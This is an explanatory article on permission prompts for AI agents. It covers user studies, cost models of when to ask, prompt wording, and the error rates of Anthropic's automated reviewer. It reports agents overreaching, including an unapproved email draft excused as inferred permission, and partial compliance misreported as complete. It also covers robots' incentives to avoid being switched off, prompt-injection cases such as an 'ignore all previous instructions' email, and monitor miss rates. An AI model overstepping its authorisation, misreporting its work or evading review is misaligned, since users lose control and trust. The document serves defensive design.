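Automated review cut the prompts further, from 18 to 10, but total time fell only from 142 seconds to 120. People spent about 8 seconds per prompt when they saw all 18 and 12 seconds when they saw only the escalated ones. The model had left them the harder decisions, so the drop in prompts overstates the time saved.

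### Why the standing rules let more through

Of the 140 rules that the 35 participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow", so lax rules don't explain the weak result.

This meant that participants had to make most of the decisions themselves. The 35 people faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, or 67%. People who had to approve every action allowed only 40% of the same kinds of overreach, and people in the automated-review group allowed 46%.

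The private-information category shows this most clearly. Both of its actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything the user needed. Ten people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Those 23 received 46 prompts about reading bank transactions or private messages and approved 32.

The participants wrote their rules without knowing what the agent would propose, and "ask" looks like the cautious choice in that situation. Yan describes the problem as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. "Ask" postpones the decision until the agent is waiting and the proposal sounds helpful.

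This doesn't explain why people with standing rules approved more than people with no rules. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the strictest people wrote "never" rules and so received fewer prompts, leaving more lenient people to answer the rest. But the group's total block rate, which includes automatic blocks, was still 20 points lower. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already done the checking, but the study can't confirm this guess because the three designs differed in several ways at once.

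Not all of these approvals were clearly mistakes. Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, but a person can read "add $12 travel insurance", think it is a good idea and agree to it. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve that kind of overreach, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it.

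The participants didn't notice any loss of protection. They rated the process on effort, uncertainty, control, understanding and willingness to use it for real, and none of the ratings differed reliably between the standing-rules group and either of the others. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is evidently a poor guide to how much overreach they stop. Participants weren't asked directly whether the agent was predictable. The closest rating was of how well they understood what each decision allowed or denied.

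Yan recruited U.S. residents through UserTesting, an online research service, and paid them $10 for about 11 minutes. The first participants joined a group at random, but later recruits all went to the standing-rules group to even up the numbers. This weakens the comparison, though the result was similar among the first 100 submissions alone. The study didn't involve anyone's real money or messages, and its four categories were broad. People might have been more willing to commit to "allow" or "never" with narrower categories, such as "messages to people I haven't written to before".

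People who were asked to approve every action in Yan's study blocked 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 14% of dangerous commands. Overreach and danger aren't the same thing, but one would expect the higher rate in Yan's study, where participants had no other work to do and saw 18 prompts in plain English, more than a third of which contained something questionable. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and saw technical commands, sometimes more than 50 before the dangerous one. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered most.

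### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask a person to approve an action depends on how likely the action is to be harmful, how bad the harm would be, and how good the person is at catching harmful actions. A simple model combines these three factors.

Suppose an action is worth V if it is good and costs H if it is harmful, and that the probability of harm is p. If the gate asks a person, that person blocks a share h of harmful actions but also wrongly refuses a share r of good ones. The interruption itself costs c. The average results of the three choices are:

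```
act     =  (1 − p)V − pH
refuse  =  0
ask     =  (1 − p)(1 − r)V − p(1 − h)H − c
```

The first term in the "ask" line is the value of the good actions the person approves. The second is the damage from the harmful actions the person misses.

Suppose an action has a value of 10 if it is good and −20 if it is harmful, and there is a 40% chance that it is harmful. The person never refuses a good action and refuses a harmful one with probability h. Interrupting them subtracts 1. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while asking has an expected value of 6 − 8(1 − h) − 1 = 8h − 3.

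If the reviewer catches every harmful action (h = 1), asking is worth 5. Asking beats refusing only if 8h − 3 is above zero, so the reviewer must catch more than 37.5% of harmful actions. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, which makes asking worth about −1.9, hardly better than letting the action run and clearly worse than blocking it.

A 40% chance of harm is very high for a single action, so the model is more informative when p varies. For any reviewer, asking is the best choice within a certain range of risk. The gate should let the action run below that range, because the interruption isn't worth it, and refuse above it, because the reviewer misses too much. The table keeps the values 10, 20 and 1 and changes only the reviewer.

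| Reviewer | Harmful actions blocked (h) | Good actions refused (r) | Asking is best when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 5% to 90% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 13% to 48% |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 0% (assumed) | 29% to 34% |
| Anthropic's testers, average | 13.6% | 0% (assumed) | Never |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0% (assumed) | Never |

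At these values, an agent shouldn't ask even a perfect reviewer about an action with a 1% chance of harm, because the interruption outweighs the harm it prevents. At the average tester's block rate, asking is never the best choice. With r at zero, h would have to exceed 15% for asking to be worthwhile at any level of risk.

The exact ranges depend on invented values, particularly the penalty for interrupting. If the penalty for a question were 0.1 instead of 1, asking the average tester would be best for risks between about 4% and 36%. Even a weak reviewer is worth consulting if the interruption does very little harm, which is presumably why approval prompts seemed like a good idea at first. Yan's figures also fit the model only loosely, because overreach isn't always harmful.

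Designers often keep approval prompts for the most dangerous actions, but in the model, high stakes justify the interruption only if the reviewer is good. If the harm is 2,000 instead of 20 and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, asking is best when the chance of harm is between about 0.06% and 4%. With a reviewer who catches 13.6%, that range shrinks to roughly 0.4% to 0.5%, and in nearly every other case the gate should decide without asking.

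### Every question makes the next one less useful

The model treats each question separately, but the testers' results suggest that frequent questions make people worse at answering. If so, the downside of each question includes some of the harm that a tired person will later fail to catch.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, one that escalates five actions a day to a person and one that escalates five hundred. The second can have the worse outcome, because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time a dangerous action arrives. The paper treats human attention as a limited resource, and its central claim is that a guard is safest when it asks fewer questions than it could. This result comes from modelling a tired reviewer on real data about risky actions, not from observing a person review five hundred of them.

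The same effect appears in the cost model with some invented numbers. Suppose an agent proposes ten doubtful actions a day, each with a 40% chance of harm like the one above, and forty routine ones that are practically safe. If the gate asks only about the ten doubtful actions, the person is alert and blocks 60% of the harmful ones. Each question is then worth 8 × 0.6 − 3 = 1.8, or 18 for the day.

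If the gate asks about all fifty actions, the person gets bored and blocks only 20% of the harmful ones. The ten doubtful actions then yield −14, and interruptions from the forty pointless questions subtract another 40. This more cautious policy leaves the user 72 worse off than asking about only the ten doubtful actions, and it lets twice as many harmful actions through.

Removing needless questions can therefore make the remaining ones safer, as well as saving the person effort. The difficulty is identifying the forty routine actions in advance. A rule can do this for actions that are easy to recognise, such as reading files in the project folder. For the rest, someone or something has to estimate the risk of each action. That estimate determines whether the person is asked, so if it is too low, a risky action can go ahead without the person seeing it.

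The model also simplifies refusal by giving it a value of zero, as if the user lost only that one action. Refusal is worth more than that if the agent then finds a safe alternative, and less if it abandons a half-finished job. The model also leaves out responses other than yes or no, such as correcting the action, which make asking more valuable when the user has something to add.

### What LookOut could take for granted

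Software designers were weighing the attention, effort and errors involved in asking users long before language models. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and tried to arrange any meetings it mentioned. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. The program opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if the probability was high, asked the user if it was in between, and did nothing if it was low.

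Horvitz derived the decision to act from expected utility, the average value of a choice weighted by how likely each outcome is. There are four outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Write q for the probability that the user wants it. The program should act when

```
q · u(act, wanted) + (1 − q) · u(act, unwanted)
      >  q · u(wait, wanted) + (1 − q) · u(wait, unwanted)
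```

Both sides are straight lines when plotted against q, and they cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. The program should act if q is above p* and wait if it is below. With the values used earlier (10 for a good action, −20 for a harmful one, 0 for doing nothing), the lines cross where 10q = 20(1 − q), at q = 2/3, so the program should act only if the chance of harm is below one third. Asking becomes attractive near the threshold, where acting and waiting are about equally good and an answer is most likely to change the decision.

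One of Horvitz's principles is that a program should consider the burden of bothering the user needlessly. LookOut also applied this to the length of its interruptions. If the user ignored a question, the program withdrew it after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help.

LookOut had two advantages over a modern agent. Its users already knew whether they wanted a meeting, so their answers were useful, and if the program guessed wrong, they only had to close a calendar window. A person asked to approve a long shell command may not know whether they want it to run, and approving it by mistake can delete their files.

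Some of the old advice still applies. When LookOut couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing or asking. An agent that isn't sure which branches count as "old" could similarly list the candidates without deleting any. The list is useful, and it does no harm if the agent has misunderstood.

### The off-switch game

LookOut's question was about what the user wanted. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examined when a machine would have any reason to let a person overrule it. They modelled this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

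Let U be the plan's value to the human. If the human allows a plan exactly when U is zero or more, the robot's gain from waiting over its best alternative is

```
gain from waiting  =  E[max(U, 0)]  −  max(E[U], 0)
```

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. The gain is never negative. In the running example, U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Waiting yields 6, because the human stops every harmful plan. The best alternative is switching off, which yields 0, so waiting gains 6. This is the earlier cost model with a perfect reviewer and no cost of interruption.

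The result depends on the robot being unsure of the sign of U and on the human's answer depending on U. A robot that already knows the sign learns nothing from the answer. If the human allows a share q of all plans regardless of merit, waiting yields q × (−2) in the example, which can never beat switching off. Someone who answers an approval prompt without reading it comes close to this case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who makes mistakes. They assumed the human allows a plan with utility U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is always right. As β rises, mistakes become more common, especially when little is at stake, and for very large β the human's choice is close to random.

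With β = 10, the human in the running example blocks 88% of harmful plans and wrongly refuses 27% of good ones. Waiting then yields about 3.4, so asking is still worthwhile if an interruption reduces that value by 1.

Under this formula, though, the human blocks more than half of harmful plans whatever the value of β. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6%, so they seem to have approved commands by default rather than weighing each one and sometimes getting it wrong. A model of human error that leaves out this default will greatly overestimate the protection an approval prompt gives.

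In the off-switch game, a robot that is fairly sure of its plan and expects poor answers does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A later paper on the game, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The proof doesn't show that this uncertainty is enough.

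This incentive matters less under an enforced ask rule, which the agent can't skip. If people answer badly, the designer can replace the question with a deny rule or a better reviewer. But a model given a written instruction such as "confirm before deleting" can skip the question, which puts it in roughly the robot's position. If the model is certain it has understood the request, it has nothing to gain by asking, even when it has misunderstood.

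## What the agent should say when it asks or refuses

People approve bad actions partly because the prompt doesn't show them what is wrong with the action. Clearer wording can help attentive reviewers notice the problem, but it won't help people who have stopped reading. Wording also matters when the agent refuses to act, because the user has only the agent's message to work out what happened and what to do next.

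### The parts of an approval prompt

Someone deciding whether to let an agent act needs to know exactly what the agent will do, what it will act on, who else the action will affect, whether anyone can undo it, how it serves the request, and how long the permission lasts. Many permission prompts show only the action, written as a command.

The exact action matters most, because that is what the user authorises. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance for interface designers from Amazon's cloud business, recommends showing the command, in the title if it is short and in a separate block if it is long. It also recommends a plain description for users who don't recognise the command. In its example of an agent requesting permission to run tests, the description adds that the command changes no files and publishes nothing.

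The user can see from the target how far the action reaches. Salerno and colleagues surveyed programmers and found that 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds. Effects on other people are harder to show because they depend on facts outside the command. In another of Amazon's examples, an agent proposes deleting three groups of databases that nobody has connected to for 30 days, and the prompt includes a warning that services still point to two of the groups.

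Before a destructive action, users often want to know whether a mistake would be permanent. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was wary of letting agents delete anything and relied on backups and Git to make errors recoverable. A useful prompt includes instructions for undoing the action and the deadline for doing so. In Amazon's sample prompt for releasing new software, the user learns that they can go back to the old version for 24 hours. If nobody can undo the action, the guidance adds either a phrase the user must type before the button works or a warning that lists everything affected.

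Users also care whether an action fits the task, and 67.3% of the surveyed programmers were less likely to grant a request that didn't. A prompt can quote the user's original instruction next to the proposed action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends, so that the user doesn't have to judge from memory.

Amazon's guidance offers three durations for a permission: this time, this chat, and always. The prompt also has to state accurately when the permission ends. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw a folder permission inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the app's history and still had it when the researchers reopened them. In a product like that, a permission labeled "allow for this session" might never end.

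### The branch deletion, rewritten

For the request to "clean up old branches", a poor prompt might look like this:

```
Allow Bash command?
git push origin --delete login-page typo-fix release-2.3

Cleaning up old branches, as you requested.

[Yes]   [Yes, and don't ask again]   [No]
```

Nothing in it is false, but the user has to know that "push origin --delete" acts on the shared server, and has no way to see that release-2.3 is still in use. With some invented details about the branches, a better prompt would be:

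```
Delete 3 branches from the shared server?

You asked:   "clean up old branches"
Command:     git push origin --delete login-page typo-fix release-2.3

Branch        Last change      By       Already in main?
login-page    14 months ago    you      yes
typo-fix      11 months ago    you      yes
release-2.3   3 weeks ago      Priya    no, 6 commits missing

Affects:     everyone who uses this server
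Undo:        login-page, typo-fix: yes, their work is in main
             release-2.3: only if someone has kept a copy
Permission:  this command, once

Agent's explanation (not checked):
"I counted branches with no changes in the last 14 days as old."

[Delete all 3]   [Choose branches]   [Don't delete]
```

"Main" is the project's primary branch, and a commit is a saved set of changes. The table lets the user spot the mistake without understanding the command, and "Choose branches" lets them fix it without typing. The option to stop asking is gone, consistent with Amazon's advice to omit the choice of duration when the agent needs approval for a single action.

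One line is enough when an agent asks to run tests. A prompt this long suits actions that are hard to reverse and affect other people, which should be rare enough that the user doesn't tire of reading the prompts.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested whether fuller prompts lead to better decisions. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't spot the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

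Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
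| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The last version added no new facts, but joined the relevant events into a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. After statistical adjustment, this reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have made no difference. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those forbidden actions with either version.

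The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the short one. In the decision model used earlier for approval prompts, asking with the short prompt is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 19% and 41%. With the best prompt, and the penalty for interrupting someone doubled to match the extra time, the range is about 21% to 49%. The best prompt is worth the extra time for riskier actions but slightly counterproductive for safer ones.

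These people were probably more alert than ordinary users. They made only 12 decisions, and since half of the requests were bad, they soon had reason to be suspicious.

### Do reasons change people's decisions?

The fuller prompts in that experiment gave people facts about an action. An agent can also give people a reason to allow the action. The best evidence on reasons comes from smartphones, where an app can explain why it requests access to the camera or the user's location.

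In *Understanding User Consent Choices*, a dissertation at Saarland University, Elbitar (2025) first tested whether giving a reason for a permission request matters. The 473 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each tried clickable mock-ups of four apps with a goal such as holding a conference call. Each app asked for a permission, either at launch or when the user reached the relevant feature. Half of the requests stated a purpose in a sentence such as "This app requires access to your camera to…".

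Participants granted 74% of requests made at launch without a reason and 92% of those made in context with one. Most of the increase came from the reason, which multiplied the odds of a grant by 2.73, while asking in context multiplied them by 1.48. A reason alone would raise the grant rate from 74% to about 89%.

People also felt better informed when they were given a reason, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale for requests at launch and 0.3 for requests in context. But when Elbitar asked them what the reason was, only 49% of the answers were right, and 45% were unrelated to it. The effect was just as strong among people who remembered at least one reason, so inattention doesn't explain it.

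The second study, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested phrasing. Elbitar built 320 explanations from interchangeable parts and showed four to each of 960 people from 31 countries. The table shows how some of the parts changed the odds that people granted permission and how well informed they felt.

| Wording | Odds of granting | Feeling informed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Names a specific purpose, such as scanning documents | No reliable change | +0.16 |
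| "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" | × 1.43 | +0.24 |
| "You can change permissions from device settings anytime" | × 1.28 | No reliable change |
| "For more information, see the privacy policy on our website" | No reliable change | +0.11 |
| "We would like…" instead of "Permission is needed" | × 0.71 | No reliable change |

The actual purpose of a request had no reliable effect on whether people agreed to it. A promise they couldn't check reliably increased agreement, and would raise a typical participant's chance of granting a vaguely worded request from about 64% to about 72%. Mentioning a privacy policy made people feel better informed, even though they got no information and no link. Polite phrasing lowered the odds of agreement, which Elbitar suggests may be because it made the permission sound optional.

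A third study used records of how Google Chrome users responded to permission requests on real websites. Explanations with a positive tone were associated with an 18% increase in grants. Covering the page with an overlay before or during the request was associated with a 41% increase, so layout may matter more than the explanation.

None of this shows that reasons improve decisions. Elbitar didn't deliberately include requests that people ought to refuse, so the phone studies had no correct answers to compare decisions against. A higher grant rate is good for the app's developer, but it is good for the user only if the request should have been granted. Participants who granted a permission felt better informed than those who refused, but less satisfied and less in control.

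The size of the effects may not carry over to agents either. A phone permission gives access to a resource such as the camera, and the user can usually withdraw it later, but approving an agent's action may allow an irreversible deletion. The participants had none of their own data at stake and saw only four requests, probably too few to cause approval fatigue. An app's developer writes one sentence for all users, whereas an agent can write a new reason for each request, after reading everything the user has told it. That could make its reasons more useful, and also more persuasive.

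### When the agent writes its own reason

An agent can mislead the user without intending to. If it has misunderstood the request, the reason it gives will repeat the misunderstanding. "Cleaning up old branches, as you requested" sounds reassuring because it uses the user's own words, but it would sound the same whether or not the user meant branches on the server. The reason is therefore least reliable when the agent has misunderstood, which is when the user most needs to catch the mistake.

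Michael and Roesner saw something similar when they asked the Claude chatbot why it had created an email draft without approval. Its explanation was that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A user who read that explanation in an approval request might well have accepted it.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of programmers had doubts about whether agents were really doing what they claimed. But doubting an agent doesn't help users much if its own description is all they can read.

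None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 seems to have shown people the same proposed action with and without a reason written by the agent. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) provides the closest evidence, though it used language models as the approvers. The models caught 30% of deceptive requests when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read text generated from the actual call.

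The obvious remedy is to have the harness write the factual parts of the prompt. It has the exact call, and it can look up which server the call will reach or who last changed a branch. The system behind the invoice experiment works this way, using a recorder that logs every call and its effects and tracks which files were used to produce which others, without relying on the agent's account of its work. The consequence statement comes from that log and links to the events behind it. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still makes that judgement.

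Facts from the harness can be wrong or incomplete too. In tests on 120 forbidden actions, the system identified 107, missed 7 and classed the other 6 as undetermined. When part of the log was missing, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 with a full log. A confident but false statement from the harness might do more damage than one from the agent, because users have more reason to believe it. The developers therefore want messages to show where evidence is missing, but they haven't yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

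The harness also can't explain why the agent chose these three branches. The agent's explanation is useful because it can expose a misunderstanding. In the rewritten prompt, the agent says it counted branches as old after 14 days, and a user who meant a year will see the error at once. "These branches are no longer needed" would be more persuasive but less useful. So an agent should state the assumption or rule it worked from and leave out reassurance. It shouldn't promise that an action is safe or reversible, since that kind of sentence persuaded Elbitar's participants without proof. If the harness can confirm that the action is safe or reversible, the prompt should include that with the facts.

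Users also need to know who wrote an explanation. In Elbitar's first study, 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the reason, when it came from the app's developer. Elbitar recommends putting the app's name before the reason, as in "{App name} says:". The label "Agent's explanation (not checked)" likewise identifies the author. Designers can withhold the agent's prose from an automated reviewer, but a person may need it to understand an unfamiliar action.

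### When the agent is the one refusing

When the agent refuses a request or the permission gate stops it, it should tell the user what it didn't do, why, what it can still do, and what the user could authorise. A reply like "I can't help with that" leaves the user unsure whether anything happened, what the problem was, and whether asking differently would help.

Research on refusals mostly concerns chatbots that decline to answer a question. *Let Them Down Easy! (2025)* reports a user study that compared full compliance with the four main alternatives: refusing directly, refusing with an explanation, redirecting the user to something else, and complying partially by giving general information without specific guidance.

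*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways language models refuse, summarizes earlier user studies. In these studies, people often found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than refusals that informed or redirected them. They also viewed a direct refusal without explanation more negatively than an answer that gave safe general information but withheld the harmful details. Because people were rating conversations, the results show which refusals they prefer, but not whether an explanation helps anyone finish a task.

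Partial answers are popular, but agents need to use them with particular care. *Let Them Down Easy!* notes that partial compliance creates an illusion of compliance, because the answer contains no phrase such as "I'm sorry, I cannot". In a chat, that may just make the refusal less unpleasant. But suppose an agent deletes two of the three branches, decides to leave release-2.3 alone, and reports that it has cleaned up the old branches. The user will wrongly believe that all three are gone from the server. Doing the permitted part of a job is often best, provided the agent clearly reports what it left out.

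In this case it could write: "I deleted login-page and typo-fix from the server. I did not delete release-2.3, because it has six commits that are not in main, and Priya made the latest one. I can list those commits for you to check. If you still want the branch deleted, you can tell me to delete release-2.3 from the server."

The last sentence is right only if the user's approval is enough to authorise the deletion. If a deny rule blocked it, the agent should name the rule and say who can change it. If nobody can authorise the action, the agent should say so, so that the user doesn't keep rephrasing the request.

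Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email that imitated a common attack on agents, with text telling the reader to ignore all previous instructions. The agent refused and referred to "OpenAI's safety checks", which tells the user where the objection came from but is of little practical use. Someone writing a harmless email about such attacks would also want to know which words caused the problem and whether they could approve the message themselves. There is a case for vagueness, since a precise explanation also helps an attacker looking for wording that gets through. That case is weaker when the agent is protecting the user from an accident, as with the branches, because the user has no reason to defeat the check.

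Amazon's guidance also covers what an agent should say when it hasn't received approval. If a request expires, the agent should state what didn't happen, for example "This request expired. Nothing was deployed." If the user cancels an action, the agent should acknowledge it, for example "Got it, skipping that step", and the decision should stay visible in the conversation.

"Got it, skipping that step" acknowledges the refusal but doesn't show how the agent understood it. A user who refuses the branch deletion may object to losing release-2.3 in particular or to any deletion on the server. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. The agent can state its interpretation: "I won't delete anything on the server. I'll look only at branches on this computer." If that is wrong, the user can correct it before the next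 call.

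## Automated reviewers that refuse with a reason

An automated reviewer is a model that approves or blocks tool calls in place of a person. It can give a reason for every refusal without anyone having to type one, and it avoids the problem of people paying less attention after fifty prompts. But it also makes mistakes, and users can't always predict which calls it will block. Anthropic has published the design and error rates of the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, so it is unusually easy to see how that reviewer works.

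### From tool call to verdict

Most calls in auto mode skip the reviewer. The user's deny, ask and allow rules apply first. Claude Code then lets through calls that only read or search files. It also lets through edits to files in the project folder, because Anthropic reasons that the user can check them later through version control. The reviewer judges the rest: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere, and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

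A broad allow rule, such as one for every Python command, would defeat this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode therefore suspends broad rules and keeps only narrow ones, such as one for a single test command.

The reviewer works in up to two steps. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, Claude Code runs it. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict. The first step is fast but blocks many harmless calls, most of which the slower second step then allows. Few calls need the second step, so it adds little delay overall.

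At both steps the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose. Otherwise the agent could claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, and the reviewer might believe it. The models that Kodathala and colleagues tested missed most deceptive requests when they read the agent's own description. Claude Code also withholds tool output, so that the reviewer can't follow any instructions an attacker has put in a web page or file.

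Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool output made it worse at spotting overreach. A reviewer given only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for because its input didn't include the request.

If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a reviewer that can't see tool output can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic says its harness now gives the reviewer a few facts directly. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted changes, the reviewer sees whether there are any.

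The reviewer also has to use rules written in ordinary prose to judge what the user has authorised. Some rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says. Most can be overridden by a listed exception or a message that describes the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites history on the shared server, but "clean up the repo" does not.

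### The typical miss

In March 2026 Anthropic published the reviewer's results on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

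The slower check cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to about 40, but it also allowed some actions that the fast check had rightly stopped. Anthropic accepted those misses because a reviewer that blocks one harmless action in twelve would be hard to work with.

The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

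In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger, a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) as consent to a force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later.

The reviewer's instructions warn against this mistake, but like other written instructions, they don't always work. Anthropic tried rewording them, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

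### Why a wrong block is cheap

When overreach is rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the reviewer is seldom wrong. If 10 of every 10,000 calls are overreach, then at Anthropic's rates the reviewer blocks about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones. About five blocks in six are then mistakes.

If every block ended the session, a job of 200 calls would have a 55% chance of failing because of a mistaken block. Auto mode instead returns the denial to the agent as the result of its call and tells it to find a safer path and not to get around the block. The job then needs about one extra attempt on average. Anthropic says the agent usually finds an alternative, but it doesn't say how much of this is due to the reason and how much to being free to try again. Only a controlled test can separate the two.

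The 55% is calculated as if wrong blocks were scattered at random, but real ones tend to cluster. If the reviewer doesn't know that a server belongs to the user's company, it may block every upload to it, including retries. Claude Code therefore goes back to asking the person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode resumes once the person approves an action.

At a 0.4% error rate, a reviewer would make three unrelated mistakes in a row about once in 16 million tries. Three refusals in a row almost always mean either that the agent keeps trying to do something it isn't allowed to do or that the reviewer lacks some fact, and a person can usually tell which. If the reviewer lacks a fact, the user can add it to the settings in plain language, for instance by naming the company's servers.

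In March, Claude Code ended a run that reached either limit if nobody was available to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked call still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working.

The reasons have also become shorter. In most sessions the agent now receives only the name of the rule that applied, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", instead of a written explanation. A label is more informative than a bare denial, but it omits the detail the agent needs to adjust. If the reviewer blocked the branch deletion with only a label such as "[Git Destructive]", the agent wouldn't learn that the problem was the shared server and that deleting merged local branches would be fine.

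The user sees the same short label. They can look up the rule's full wording, or open a list of recent denials and let the agent retry one. This takes some effort, but only when the user disagrees with a block.

### Comparing the reviewer with people

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It supported the decision with the study of 1,053 testers, who stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

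Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Showing the testers every command the reviewer had allowed would have raised the overall block rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These commands were clearly dangerous, though, and had been swapped into the session from outside. The reviewer rarely had to decide whether a vague request covered a plausible action, which is where it made most of its mistakes in March. The 89% is therefore good evidence that it recognises danger, but weaker evidence that it can tell whether a user has authorised an action.

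Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

The reviewer may account for less of that gap than it seems. Users had chosen auto mode, which wasn't yet the default, and some of them avoid it for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, includes an interview with an engineer who switches to checking each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do that, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when the two methods of review are equally good.

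Anthropic also commissioned tests in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to improve the reviewer, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update can therefore change the verdict on a call even if the user's settings stay the same.

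Anthropic has an interest in these results because auto mode makes its product more convenient. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Someone who turns off auto mode for one delicate job knows that the next few commands matter, and is more likely to read them than the testers were. The testers caught few dangerous commands, but they were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts.

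### Independent tests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with AmPermBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of unsafe actions. Some of those had skipped review, but the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it saw. It also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed, or 19.8% of all safe actions.

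Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their test focuses on actions at the edge of what the user has authorised, which are rare in ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since then. Still, the results fit the March finding that the reviewer has trouble judging what the user has authorised. More precise requests didn't clearly lower the miss rate. Auto mode missed 80.8% of unsafe actions when the request was an explicit command, 87.8% when it was vaguest, and 72.7%, the lowest rate, when it was somewhere in between.

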